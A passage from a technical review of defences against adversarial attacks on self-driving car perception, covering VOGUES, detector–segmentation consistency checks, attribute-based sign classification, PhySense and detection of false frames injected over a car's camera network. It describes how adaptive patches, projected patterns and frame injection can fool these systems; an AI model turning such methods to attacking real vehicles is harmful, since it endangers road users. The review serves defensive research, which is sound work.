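To evade VOGUES, an attacker has to change the truck's class and make the pose model detect a person's body parts where the truck is. A digital attack with no limit on its pixel changes can always do this, so Muller and colleagues measured how large the changes had to be.

According to the paper's abstract, the changes must be 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on trackers, but the main text gives 49.9% stronger than in attacks that aren't designed to evade VOGUES. The second figure looks mislabelled and is probably the size of the change itself, because the average pixel changed by 127.27 steps out of 255, which is 49.9% of the full range, and the stated margins of error match in the same way. An increase of 30 times would mean that ordinary attacks changed pixels by about 4 steps, which fits the paper's description of their noise as almost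 imperceptible. The paper doesn't give the average for ordinary attacks, so this remains a guess.

A change of half the full range is conspicuous, but a bright screen can produce it. Muller and colleagues also simulated attacks on 40 videos in which the attacker could alter only surfaces that a projector could reach, but with unlimited brightness. About 85% of these attacks succeeded, compared with all of the unrestricted ones. VOGUES detected 10%, and another 5% failed on their own. In a similar test, PercepGuard caught nearly all the large-area attacks when it also used the car's speed, though those attacks had a different goal.

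VOGUES did better against attacks that used real equipment. It flagged every successful adaptive attack in a set of 86 real-world videos, because the projector was too weak to hide all the original parts. It still raised alarms more than half the time against the drone attack in *FlyTrap*. Its strength against an informed attacker seems to depend heavily on how well the attacker can reproduce the computed pattern.

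### Comparing two networks

A self-driving car may already run a second network whose labels could conflict with the detector's. An instance segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to each object and gives the object a class. Chen and colleagues at Qualcomm compare the output of such a network with that of an ordinary object detector.

An object from one network matches an object from the other if they overlap enough, for example with an IoU above 0.5, and have the same class. The check calculates the share of matched objects for each network and combines the two shares with a harmonic mean:

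C_det = matched pairs / objects from the detector

C_seg = matched pairs / objects from the segmentation network

consistency score = 2 × C_det × C_seg / (C_det + C_seg)

Suppose the detector reports 8 objects, the segmentation network reports 10, and 8 pairs match. The matched share is 1 for the detector and 0.8 for the segmentation network, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.89. If an attack makes the detector report 100 objects with the same 8 matches, its share falls to 0.08. The score falls to 0.15, because a harmonic mean is low when either share is low. An ordinary average would fall only to 0.44.

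The score works less well when a single label is wrong. The formula simplifies to

consistency score = 2 × matched pairs / (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation network)

If an attack changes only the truck's class, 7 pairs match instead of 8 and the score falls from 0.89 to 0.78. The attack would go undetected with a cut-off of 0.75, which is already high enough to flag some clean images. If the truck and one car were the only objects in view, the score would fall from 1 to 0.5. The self-driving car could instead raise an alarm whenever two overlapping objects have different classes, but this rule would need its own test for false alarms.

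In their main test, Chen and colleagues attacked whole images. They changed the pixels of each of 1,000 BDD100K images in 40 small steps, each chosen to increase one network's error, while keeping every pixel within 16 of its original value on the 0-to-255 scale. They tested all 30 pairings of six detectors with five segmentation networks. The area under the ROC curve was above 0.85 for every pair, above 0.95 for most, and 0.999 for the best.

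### When the attack fools both networks

An attack on one network often works on another. In one case, noise computed against a Faster R-CNN detector cut its mean average precision from 30.2 to 0.18 out of 100. The same noise cut a segmentation network's score from 19.8 to 1.5. Both networks used the same backbone, the layers that extract visual features.

The check could still detect this attack because the two networks made different mistakes. The detector reported many more false objects than the segmentation network did, especially riders and motorcycles, so most of them had no match in the other network's output.

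Chen and colleagues recommend pairing similar networks because such pairs agree closely on clean images and disagree strongly under attack. This leaves a wide gap in which to set the threshold for detecting an attack. Pairs with different designs agree less, even on clean images.

This advice contradicts the reasoning behind VOGUES, and it may hold only for attacks meant to cause as many errors as possible. An attacker who wants a truck labelled "person" needs both networks to make that mistake. Similar networks might be more likely to both make it, but the experiments didn't test attacks that aim for a chosen class.

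The researchers tested attacks on both networks at once. The joint attack increased both networks' errors. The adaptive attack also rewarded similar outputs to keep the consistency score high.

| Attack | Detector precision | Segmentation precision | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation network only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
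| Joint | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack closed about half the gap between the single-network attacks and clean images. The area under the ROC curve was still 0.95 when nearly all of the attack's weight was on agreement.

That result is good, but it may not apply to the pairs that Chen and colleagues recommend. The precision figures come from pairing a RetinaNet detector with a Mask R-CNN segmentation network, which have different backbones. The attack was also designed to disrupt the whole image. If an attacker made both networks label only the truck as "person", all the objects would still match and the score would not change.

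The complete system ran at 20 frames per second, and the two networks together took up 350 megabytes. The check doesn't need earlier frames, so at that speed it could respond in about 0.05 seconds.

In a physical test, the researchers printed an altered stop sign and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still found it, and the car's computer logged an alarm. The researchers had computed the sign's pattern to fool only the detector, so this test doesn't show what would happen if a printed pattern targeted both networks.

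### Shape, colour and text on traffic signs

Bounding boxes and motion can't distinguish a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, but the two differ in shape, colour and text. Muller and colleagues suggest extending VOGUES to signs by using six points around a sign's outline as its parts. This could confirm that an object is a sign, but probably not which kind.

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, combined a sign classifier with extra models that each look for an attribute. Logical rules connect the attributes to the signs. Some rules state what a sign must have, such as "a stop sign is an octagon". Others state what is enough to identify it, such as "a sign that reads STOP is a stop sign". Each rule has a weight learned from data, and so does the classifier's answer:

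probability of an answer ∝ exp(sum of the weights that support it)

Suppose stickers make the classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, while the other models still find an octagon and the word STOP. With invented weights of 2 for the classifier and 3 for each rule, the sums are:

| Evidence | Stop sign | Another sign |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's answer: speed limit | 0 | 2 |
| Text: STOP | 3 | 0 |
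| Shape: octagon | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

The probability of a stop sign is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵), or 73%, so the text outweighs the classifier's answer. The octagon fits both answers because, under the rule, an octagon doesn't have to be a stop sign. Shape helps when the classifier mistakes another sign for a stop sign. *COLEP* (2024), which describes a later system of this kind, gives the example of a speed-limit sign that the classifier reads as a stop sign with 90% confidence. The octagon detector finds no octagon, so the rule corrects the answer.

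Gürel and colleagues tested their system on 12 types of sign. It raised a standard classifier's accuracy from 5% to 87.5% against the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, without reducing accuracy on clean signs. Every accuracy in the sticker test is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that the test used only 40 images. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the 87.5% is about 74% to 95%.

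The gain was smaller against faint noise spread over the whole sign. Accuracy rose from 43% to 72% when the noise changed pixel values by up to 8 out of 255, and from 4% to 26% when it changed them by up to 32.

Gürel and colleagues also proved that adding attribute models can help even if each model is fairly weak. In a simplified case with n models for each type of rule,

accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

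where α is how often a model gives the right evidence and ε is how often it gives misleading evidence. If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.3, five models of each type guarantee an accuracy of 92%, and ten guarantee 99%. But the proof assumes that the models make errors independently. One pattern that fools the shape, colour and text models together would break that assumption.

The experiments don't show how likely this is. The white-box attacks targeted only the main classifier, so any effect on the attribute models was accidental. In the black-box tests, the researchers also computed attacks on an imitation of the whole system, but these are weaker than attacks computed with full knowledge of the real one.

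Distance limits these checks too. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide is about 37 pixels wide at 20 metres but only 12 at 60 metres. At that distance, its letters, about a third as tall as the sign, would be about 4 pixels high. Shape and colour might still be usable, but the text probably wouldn't be.

Muller and colleagues compared this system with three other checks on BDD100K, using attacks that changed stop signs into pedestrians.

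| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| VOGUES | 98.48% | 1.78% |
| PercepGuard | 99% | 5% |
| SCEME | 81.67% | 8.33% |
| Sign attributes (Gürel and colleagues) | 93.75% | 0% |

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the comparison is loose. PercepGuard's two figures match the headline results in its own paper, so they may not come from a new test. A sign labelled "pedestrian" is also much easier to catch than a sign labelled as a different sign.

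### Attacks on the attributes themselves

Some later systems infer the class entirely from attributes. Chen and Zhao (2025) studied one such system in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. It recognises attributes such as colour, shape and symbol, then calculates the class from them. They proved that its resistance to attack depends only on the attribute recogniser, so an attacker who can make the recogniser misread the attributes can also change the class.

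Their improved version tolerates some false attributes. In their example, a no-entry sign is red and round and has a slash. If an attack makes the recogniser report blue instead of red, the other two attributes still point to a no-entry sign. The number of errors that the method is designed to absorb is

tolerated errors = (smallest difference between any two classes − 1) / 2, rounded down

where the difference is the number of attributes that distinguish the classes. If every pair of signs differed in colour, shape and symbol, the method could absorb one error. But signs for 50 and 80 kilometres per hour differ only in the number, so the formula gives zero. It uses the closest pair in the whole set, which means that including these two signs would remove the guaranteed tolerance for every other sign as well.

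In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) describe attacks that make a network contradict a rule that is true of real signs, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". For example, the network might report both attributes but not the sign. They use these attacks to train networks to be more consistent. An attack that changes the attributes and the class together could still satisfy the rule.

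Text can also be misleading evidence. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested ContraNet, a defence that looks for inconsistencies in an image's meaning. ContraNet detected false signs without text but missed those with text, even though people might not have been able to read it. A text check would have to recognise the actual word or number, since letter-like shapes alone are weak evidence.

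Another check counts the shapes in a sign's image, because an attack may add many that a normal sign doesn't have. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) compared 476 clean and 1,158 attacked images taken from a moving vehicle, and the clean images generally contained fewer shapes. The study chose its shape-count threshold using its own recordings of one kind of attack. A false sign with few shapes could pass the check.

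Other researchers have tried to make the sign classifier harder to fool. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) trained classifiers to associate signs with written descriptions. Accuracy improved by up to 12.5 percentage points under attacks with shadows and 13.2 points under attacks with natural light. The method adds no computation while the car is driving, but it doesn't flag the classifier's mistakes.

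A vision-language model could check the labels assigned by a car's existing software. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, vision-language models adapted to driving lost less than 8% of their accuracy on average under attack, while ordinary networks lost between 33% and 74%. The paper also explores running such a model alongside the existing software. A disagreement about a sign could then raise an alarm, unless the attacker designed the pattern to fool both.

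## Combining size, texture, behaviour and interaction

An attacker can put a full-length picture of a person on the back of a truck, but the truck is still 2.5 metres wide, has a metal body and moves with the traffic. PhySense uses facts like these to work out each object's class separately from the detector. If its class differs from the detector's, it raises an alarm and outputs its own class as a correction.

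Yu and colleagues built PhySense on four kinds of evidence: physical size, surface texture, behaviour, and interaction with other road users. An attack might falsify one of these, but PhySense combines all four and analyses every object in the scene together.

### Boxes in three dimensions

PhySense estimates each object's size in metres and its path along the road with a neural network adapted from *Monocular Quasi-Dense 3D Object Tracking* (2021), a method that detects and tracks objects in three dimensions with a single camera. A flat bounding box gives neither the size nor the path, so the network outputs the eight corners of a three-dimensional box for each object. The average of the corners gives the object's position.

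Positions in successive frames then give the object's velocity and acceleration. If f is the number of frames per second and c is the position,

acceleration = f² × (c now − 2 × c one frame ago + c two frames ago)

This calculation magnifies small errors. At five frames per second, a 10-centimetre error in the middle position changes the acceleration by 5 metres per second squared, more than half the deceleration of an emergency stop. At 30 frames per second, the same error would change it by 180 metres per second squared. PhySense ignores vertical motion, which on a road is usually too slight to distinguish from measurement noise.

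### Class from size

To turn a measurement into a class, PhySense divides each dimension into ranges, or bins, and counts how many objects of each class in a labelled dataset fall into each bin. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(class given bin) = P(bin given class) × P(class) / P(bin)

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 objects: 700 cars, 200 people and 100 trucks. These numbers and the counts in the table are invented.

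| Measurement | Cars | People | Trucks | Most likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 2.6 m wide | 7 | 0 | 40 | Truck (85%) |
| 1.6 to 1.8 m high | 140 | 100 | 2 | Car (58%) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 m wide | 0 | 120 | 0 | Person (100%) |

For the truck with the screen, the first row gives 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.047, or 85%. The truck's width does not support the label "person".

The other two rows describe a real pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide. Based on height alone, "car" is more likely (0.58) than "person" (0.41), because cars are so common in the dataset. The width, however, gives "person" a probability of 1. PhySense adds the probabilities for each class, so "person" scores 1.41 and "car" scores 0.58.

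The more usual way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the probabilities. Adding them instead means that no single measurement can rule out a class. This keeps a bad measurement from eliminating the true class, but it also limits what a good measurement can do. No person in this dataset is 2.5 metres wide, but an object correctly measured at that width could still be classified as a person if the other evidence were strong enough.

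### Texture

A car's painted metal and a pedestrian's clothes have different fine patterns of light and dark. PhySense measures them with local binary patterns, which record whether each of a pixel's eight neighbours is brighter or darker than the pixel, giving 256 possible patterns. PhySense counts the patterns in eight small regions chosen at random inside the object's box, and a classifier of 100 decision trees turns the counts into a probability for each class.

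Sampling several regions limits the influence of a patch. If a screen covers 40% of the truck's box, a single random region has a 40% chance of landing on it. With eight random regions, the chance that most of them land on the screen is only about 17%. In the tests, PhySense recovered the true class of 95.2% of attacked objects with one region and 98.3% with eight.

### Behaviour

The behaviour model is an LSTM that processes an object's recent positions, velocities, accelerations and sizes both forwards and backwards in time. An attention layer then gives more weight to the most informative moments. The model outputs a probability for each of several behaviours, such as "vehicle turning left".

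Few datasets label behaviour in this way. Yu and colleagues started from LOKI, which has 14 behaviours but covers only vehicles and pedestrians. Three annotators extended the list to other classes by watching animated boxes from nuScenes and KITTI and discussing the labels until they agreed. They produced 13,857 labelled examples, which Yu and colleagues have published along with the trained model.

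PhySense then uses physical rules to correct the network's output. It sets the probability of any behaviour that breaks a rule to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the network gives the truck 50% for "person walking", 30% for "vehicle driving straight" and 20% for "vehicle parked" (again, invented numbers). Because the truck's position is changing, a rule removes "parked", which leaves 62.5% for walking and 37.5% for driving. If another rule capped walking speed below the truck's speed, only driving would remain.

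### Interactions between road users

Other drivers react to a truck as a truck, whatever class the self-driving car's software assigns it. A driver behind the truck keeps a distance and matches its speed, which is evidence about what the object is.

PhySense first identifies which objects are interacting. It extends the paths of two objects to the point where they would cross and estimates when each object would get there. A car 30 metres from that point travelling at 10 metres per second and a cyclist 15 metres from it travelling at 5 metres per second would both arrive in 3 seconds, so one of them will probably have to give way. PhySense counts two objects as interacting if they would both arrive soon and at nearly the same time. It also checks whether the areas in which they risk a collision overlap, which covers objects that are close together but whose paths don't cross.

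A set of rules then uses measurements such as distance, angle and speed to assign the pair one of 25 types of interaction, such as a vehicle yielding to a cyclist. The rules cover only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They need other road users nearby, so they add little on an empty highway.

### Choosing all the labels together

PhySense combines the evidence in a conditional random field, a statistical model that scores a whole set of labels at once. Each object is a node in a graph, and each interaction links two nodes. In simplified form,

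score = sum over objects of (size and texture support + behaviour weight × behaviour support) + sum over links of interaction weight

The behaviour weight depends on the object's proposed label, and the interaction weight depends on the labels at both ends of the link. Training adjusts the weights so that the true labels tend to score highest.

Suppose the screen has distorted the evidence about the truck so much that "person" scores slightly higher than "truck". Another car is following the truck. With invented scores, the link between them can reverse the result:

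| Labels | Front object alone | Following car alone | Link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, car | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Person, car | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

With five classes and ten objects, there are nearly 10 million possible sets of labels. PhySense doesn't try them all, but reducing the number still helps. It matches each object with its three-dimensional box in earlier frames and keeps the old label if that label still agrees with the detector's class. If this settles eight of the ten objects, only 25 sets remain. An attacked object's old label normally disagrees with the detector's class, so PhySense works out its label afresh.

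### Making it fast enough

The first version took about 0.07 seconds if its steps ran one after another. Texture analysis took more than half of that, 0.0365 seconds, because it processes eight regions for every object. Building the graph and choosing the labels took 0.026 seconds, and the behaviour network and interaction rules together took less than 0.002 seconds.

Most of this work runs on the main processor, which has several cores. The regions don't depend on one another, so the cores can analyse them at the same time. The number of objects rarely changes much between frames, so PhySense uses the previous frame's count to decide how many parallel tasks to start.

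The software also uses pipelining, so while one stage chooses labels for a frame, an earlier stage is already analysing the next. This increases the number of frames it can handle per second, but each frame still has to pass through every stage.

With both changes, the average time fell to 0.037 seconds per input. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.1 metres in that time. The computer had an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics processor, so a car's own hardware could be slower. The published timing breakdown also leaves out the network that produces the 3D boxes.

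The researchers had a simulated car follow a set path with and without PhySense to see whether running it affected the driving. The two paths differed by an average of less than 3 centimetres in each direction.

### Results on recorded and simulated traffic

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on nuScenes, KITTI and 2,000 videos from the Carla simulator. They simulated attacks that used Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, projected patterns, and patches first designed to attack image-captioning software. The patches turned with the object and disappeared when their surface no longer faced the camera. For the stickers and projections, large patches filled about 15% of the area available to the attacker and small ones about 4%.

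| Patch size | Dataset | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | nuScenes | 99.65% | 98.34% | 5.14% |
| Large | KITTI | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Large | Carla | 99.88% | 98.86% | 5.05% |
| Small | nuScenes | 100% | 98.15% | 4.76% |
| Small | KITTI | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Small | Carla | 99.85% | 98.94% | 5.23% |

PhySense detects slightly more attacks than it corrects because it raises an alarm whenever its predicted class differs from the detector's, even if its own prediction is also wrong.

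The paper also gives a false negative rate of about 5.5% for nuScenes, which is inconsistent with the table. It defines a false negative as an object that both the detector and PhySense misclassified. PhySense gave the wrong class to fewer than 2% of the attacked objects in nuScenes, so the false negative rate must also be below 2%.

Confusion between cars and trucks is the main source of the remaining errors. If it also causes most of the false alarms, merging the two classes could considerably reduce the 5% false-alarm rate. Yu and colleagues don't report results with the classes merged.

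As in the comparison with PercepGuard, the tests included only objects that the detector had classified correctly before the attack. This excluded many of the hardest objects, such as those that are distant, half hidden or unusual in shape. PhySense would probably misjudge many of them too, so its results are likely to be worse on the full range of objects found on the road.

Some of the behaviour examples also came from nuScenes and KITTI, the datasets that supplied the test recordings. Even if no clip was used for both training and testing, the two sets of footage shared roads and cameras.

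### Lower results in a later test

In *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception*, Liu, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested PhySense again as a comparison for their own defence, using a newer detector, YOLOv8, and patches 60 to 100 pixels wide. The table gives three of their results for PhySense.

| Attack | Dataset | Attacks detected | Labels corrected | False alarm rate |
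|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large stickers | KITTI | 97.5% | 92.5% | 4.2% |
| Large stickers | nuScenes | 91.5% | 86.5% | 8.8% |
| Small projected patterns | nuScenes | 81.8% | 72.8% | 14.5% |

These results are clearly worse than the originals. PhySense missed nearly one in five of the attacks that used small projected patterns, on the dataset where it had originally missed almost none.

One reason for caution about the new figures is that researchers have little incentive to tune a competing method as thoroughly as their own. Another is that the false alarm rate, which should depend only on unattacked objects, rises from 8.8% to 14.5% on nuScenes when the attack changes. Counting unattacked objects in attacked scenes could explain the rise, but the researchers don't say whether they did this. Even so, the difference is large enough that the original 99% needs confirmation from a group without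 a rival defence.

Liu and colleagues argue that PhySense analyses appearance and motion separately and combines them too late. Their own network lets the motion data influence how it processes the image, then predicts a class from each. It measures how far the two predictions differ with

E = sum over classes of (motion probability − appearance probability) × ln(motion probability / appearance probability)

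If E exceeds 0.2, the network uses the class predicted from motion. For example, if appearance gives 70% for person and 30% for truck, and motion gives the reverse, E is 0.68 and the label becomes "truck". If the percentages are 60% and 40% instead, E is 0.16 and the label stays "person", even though the most likely class based on motion is still truck.

On nuScenes with large stickers, this defence detected 93.5% of attacks and corrected 92.1%, with a false alarm rate of 4.1%. It took 0.019 seconds per frame, less than half as long as PhySense. When the attacker knew the defence and tried to make the two predictions agree, detection fell to 76.1% and correction to 72.4%.

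### What each kind of evidence contributes

To find out which evidence PhySense depends on, Yu and colleagues removed one kind at a time and retrained the system.

| Evidence removed | Labels corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Interaction | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

Removing any one of the four kinds of evidence lowered the result by more than nine percentage points, so none is redundant. Size matters most by a wide margin. The experiment doesn't show how much each kind contributes to detection alone, or how it affects false alarms.

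The choice of technique mattered much less. Two other ways of describing texture gave 96.0% and 97.1%, and two other behaviour networks gave 97.7% and 97.3%.

### Cleaning the image instead

Another way to recover the true class is to remove the attack from the image before the detector processes it. Yu and colleagues compared PhySense with two such defences.

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2021) describes a defence against universal patches, which make a network assign the same wrong class to any object. The defence finds the region with the most influence on the network's output and pastes it into images of other classes. If the network assigns those images the same class as the original image, the defence treats the region as a patch. It then replaces the region with content from a generative network. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) explains that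 the generative network can rely on the rest of the image being intact.

Jujutsu recovered the true class of only 11.4% of attacked objects, mainly because it missed 79.8% of the attacks. A pattern that makes a truck look like a person to the detector may do nothing when pasted onto a bicycle, in which case it passes Jujutsu's test. The region Jujutsu picked also had an average IoU of only 0.51 with the real patch. If the two regions were the same size, that would leave about a third of the patch in place.

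The other defence, DiffPure, processes the whole image rather than looking for a patch. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use (*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, 2022). DiffPure changed the detector's answer for 98.2% of attacked images, but only 25.8% of the new answers were right, so it corrected 25.3% of attacked images overall. Some vehicles in the cleaned images had extra wheel shapes.

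The comparison put both defences at a disadvantage. Jujutsu faced attacks outside its intended scope. DiffPure's diffusion model was trained on 256 × 256 pixel images, while the detector used 416 × 416, and the researchers attribute the strange shapes to this mismatch. A model trained at the right size might do much better. Liu and colleagues got a similar correction rate of 27.1% for DiffPure, with a false alarm rate of 36.5%.

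Speed would still be an obstacle, since the DiffPure paper calls the method unsuitable for real-time tasks. *DiffAttack* (2023) also reports an attack designed to defeat this kind of cleaning. Yu and colleagues nevertheless suggest adding a fast image-cleaning step to PhySense as another layer of defence.

### Road tests with a Tesla

For the road tests, the researchers drove a Tesla Model 3 for 8.6 hours through parking lots and residential areas and along main roads and highways. The car's cameras recorded the video. The researchers later ran their own detector and PhySense on it, so the tests don't show how Tesla's software would respond to the attacks.

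The targets were a small two-door car and an SUV. The researchers fitted them with printed patches or screens, or projected patterns onto them with a 4,000-lumen projector. Screens and projections often failed in daylight, so the researchers tested these two methods in garages and on roads in the evening.

Yu and colleagues report that correction accuracy was comparable to the dataset results. They attribute a slight drop to passing pedestrians, bicycles and vehicles that hid the target. PhySense carries labels over from earlier frames, so short interruptions did little harm, but it couldn't make up for long ones. The average run time was 0.039 seconds.

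### Attackers who know about PhySense

An adaptive attacker has to make PhySense and the detector agree on the same false class. Yu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this:

- disrupting the texture and behaviour analysis
- raising the false class's score in the detector and in PhySense's final output
- getting a false label accepted in several frames so that PhySense would carry it forward

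Parts of PhySense, such as its rules, have no gradients, so an attacker can't calculate how a small change to a pixel would affect the result. The researchers instead attacked it with a genetic algorithm, which tests many patterns, keeps the best and combines them to make new ones.

In the test recordings, 12.0% of the first method's patterns got past PhySense at least once, compared with 7.0% of the second's and none of the third's. Most patterns could fool both systems at some point, but the two rarely output the same wrong class for long enough, and the attacks seldom worked on the road.

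The 12.0% isn't comparable to PercepGuard's 12.55% against its largest adaptive patches, because it is the share of patterns that succeeded at least once, while PercepGuard's figure is the share of attacked cars that got through.

The search was also fairly weak. The second method had to run the whole defence on every training sample for each candidate pattern, and Yu and colleagues expect it would do better with more time. Attackers can also replace the parts that lack gradients with smooth approximations, a standard technique that the DiffPure researchers included in their tests.

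None of the three methods directly targeted size, which is a larger gap. The researchers chose texture and behaviour partly because PhySense gives them high weights, but removing size did far more damage in their own experiment. A neural network estimates size from the same camera images that the detector uses. The simulated patches were computed to fool the detector, so this network's three-dimensional boxes could stay accurate. An attacker could instead compute a pattern that makes the detector report a person and narrows the box. The false box would also affect the behaviour and interaction evidence, since both use the object's position and speed.

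A laser scanner (LiDAR) would make this much harder. But when Yu and colleagues replaced the camera-based boxes with boxes from a LiDAR detector in Baidu's Apollo software, accuracy fell to 85.6%. The LiDAR detector sometimes missed objects, even though nobody had tampered with the laser data. They suggested combining the boxes from both sensors but did not test this.

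## Detecting false images injected between camera and computer

An attacker with access to a car's network could change the video on its way from the camera to the driving software, for example by inserting a stop sign or a red light. The false object would exist only in the data, unlike a truck with a screen on it, which is a real object that the software misreads.

Man and colleagues exclude this attack from PercepGuard's scope because they reason that an attacker who could change the video could also reach the CAN bus, the internal network that carries commands to the brakes and engine.

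Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, describe a car in which that argument fails. Modern cars put the CAN bus behind a gateway that filters traffic, but a camera may send its video over a less protected Ethernet network. Someone who breaks into another device on the Ethernet can then reach the video without reaching the brakes. The attacker they consider is a thief who wants to stop a vehicle safely and steal it or its cargo. Stopping it safely with direct commands takes detailed knowledge of the brakes, gears and engine, but a thief who injects a false stop sign can rely on the car's own software to stop it.

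PercepGuard might catch a crude version of this attack, because a sign pasted into the same corner of every frame would not follow the track of a real sign. But an attacker who can write any pixels could make the sign grow and move as a real one would.

### The test car and the attack

Peri and Wool used a Kia Niro whose front camera sent uncompressed 1936 × 1216-pixel frames over Ethernet using the GigE Vision standard. Their tool could replace a whole frame, a horizontal stripe, or only a patch containing the sign. A separate neural network, MobileNet, looked for signs in the altered video in place of the driving software, so no car braked in response.

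The tool can copy the previous frame, paste a sign into it and send part of the result as the current frame. But the researchers assume it has no time to intercept the current frame, edit it and pass it on.

### Watching the traffic and the video

The first group of defences is passive, which means that they only observe. Four detectors monitor the data that accompanies each frame:

- settings that should never change, such as the image size
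- the frame number, which should rise by one each time
- the time stamp
- the time stamp compared with a separate clock

Three more compare each frame with the one before. One raises an alarm if the two frames are almost identical, which would catch an attacker who repeatedly sends the same picture. Another raises an alarm if the colours change too much, and the third does so if distinctive points in the image don't reappear close to where they were.

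A simple attack set off most of these alarms. The attacker paused the camera and repeatedly sent one picture of a stop sign, with the correct image size and rising frame numbers. The check for identical frames and the comparison with a separate clock detected the attack throughout, while the colour and motion checks responded when the picture appeared and disappeared. The frame-number check missed the start of the attack and raised a false alarm when the network lost some data.

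*Convolutional Neural Network-based Intrusion Detection System for AVTP Streams* (2021) describes an earlier neural-network detector for a similar attack, in which someone recorded the data packets for one video frame and sent them repeatedly.

A more sophisticated attacker changes only part of a genuine frame. The frame's size, number and time stamp are still real, so a detector has to look for signs of the attack in the video itself. Peri and Wool tested the colour and motion checks on 10,000 pairs of frames from their own car and 100,000 pairs from BDD100K.

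| What the attacker replaces | Colour check | Motion check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | Few errors | Few errors |
| Stripe | Acceptable | Very poor |
| Patch, BDD100K | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

The formula for the colour check explains why it fails on small changes. The check sorts pixels into 3,000 groups by hue and saturation and compares the share of pixels in each group:

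distance = √(1 − sum over groups of √(share before × share after))

The distance between two frames is 0 if their colour shares are identical and 1 if they have no colours in common. Replacing a fraction s of the pixels can add at most √s to the distance. A stripe tall enough for MobileNet to recognise the stop sign covers 135 of the 1,216 rows, so it adds at most 0.33. A square patch of the same height covers 0.8% of the frame and adds at most 0.09. On the researchers' recordings, thresholds from 0.35 to 0.45 caught every full-frame stop sign without a false alarm, but they would miss a patch unless the scene itself was also changing quickly.

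Even whole injected frames were not always easy to detect. For an injected red light, the miss rate fell below 1% only when the false alarm rate rose above 5%. At 20 frames per second, that would be about one false alarm per second.

### Asking the camera for a random width

The second kind of defence is active. Before each frame, the defence asks the camera for a randomly chosen image width, then checks whether the frame that arrives has that width. With b random bits per frame, there are 2^b possible widths:

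width = 1,936 − 2k, where k is a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1

The width changes in steps of two because of how the sensor arranges its colour filters. Three bits give eight widths, from 1,936 down to 1,922 pixels.

A whole false frame with the wrong width raises an alarm, but an injected stripe or patch with the wrong row length doesn't, because the frame's declared width is still genuine. The false rows don't line up, however. If each row is 2 pixels too long, it starts 2 pixels further along than the last, and a sign 100 rows tall leans sideways by 200 pixels. The sign's colours can also change, from red to green for example. MobileNet then usually fails to recognise the sign.

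An attacker who knows all of this, including the list of widths, still can't predict the next width, even from past ones, because the defence chooses each with a random number generator. The defence sends the width to the camera over the control channel, which is separate from the video. In Peri and Wool's model, the attacker can read only the video, so he doesn't learn the width until the genuine frame is arriving, which is too late to prepare a matching fake.

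The camera sometimes responds one frame late, so the check accepts either of the last two requested widths. This makes a whole false frame easier to get through than a stripe or patch:

chance of detecting a whole frame = (1 − 1/2^b)²

chance of spoiling a stripe or patch = 1 − 1/2^b

| Random bits | Whole frames detected, predicted | Whole frames detected, measured | Stripes and patches spoiled, predicted |
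|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 43% | 75% |
| 3 | 77% | 73% | 87.5% |

The measured rates combine results from day, night, city and highway driving, which differed little. All three rates are lower than predicted, and the gap is large with one bit, although the paper describes them as close to the predictions.

### How long a false sign can last

Peri and Wool estimate that the driving software has to detect the sign continuously for 2.58 to 5.25 seconds to stop the car, or at least 52 frames in a row at 20 frames per second. With three random bits, the best attacks fell far short of 52 consecutive undetected frames.

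| What the attacker replaces | Longest success | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 0.2 s | 0.19% |
| Stripe | 0.15 s | 0.19% |
| Patch | 0.15 s | 0.85% |

These are the longest runs in a fairly small test, with 1,040 whole-frame injections at this setting. A longer attack would eventually produce longer undetected runs, but each extra frame makes an undetected run nearly four times rarer.

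The number of random bits matters more than one of the paper's figures suggests. With a single bit, Peri and Wool calculate that an attacker would wait an average of 15 million years for 52 successes in a row. That is right for stripes and patches, which succeed half the time. For whole frames, which pass three times in four, the same formula gives about a week, although alarms would sound throughout. With three bits, the wait is far longer than the age of the universe in both cases. (The formula treats frames as independent, which is only roughly true when the check accepts two widths.)

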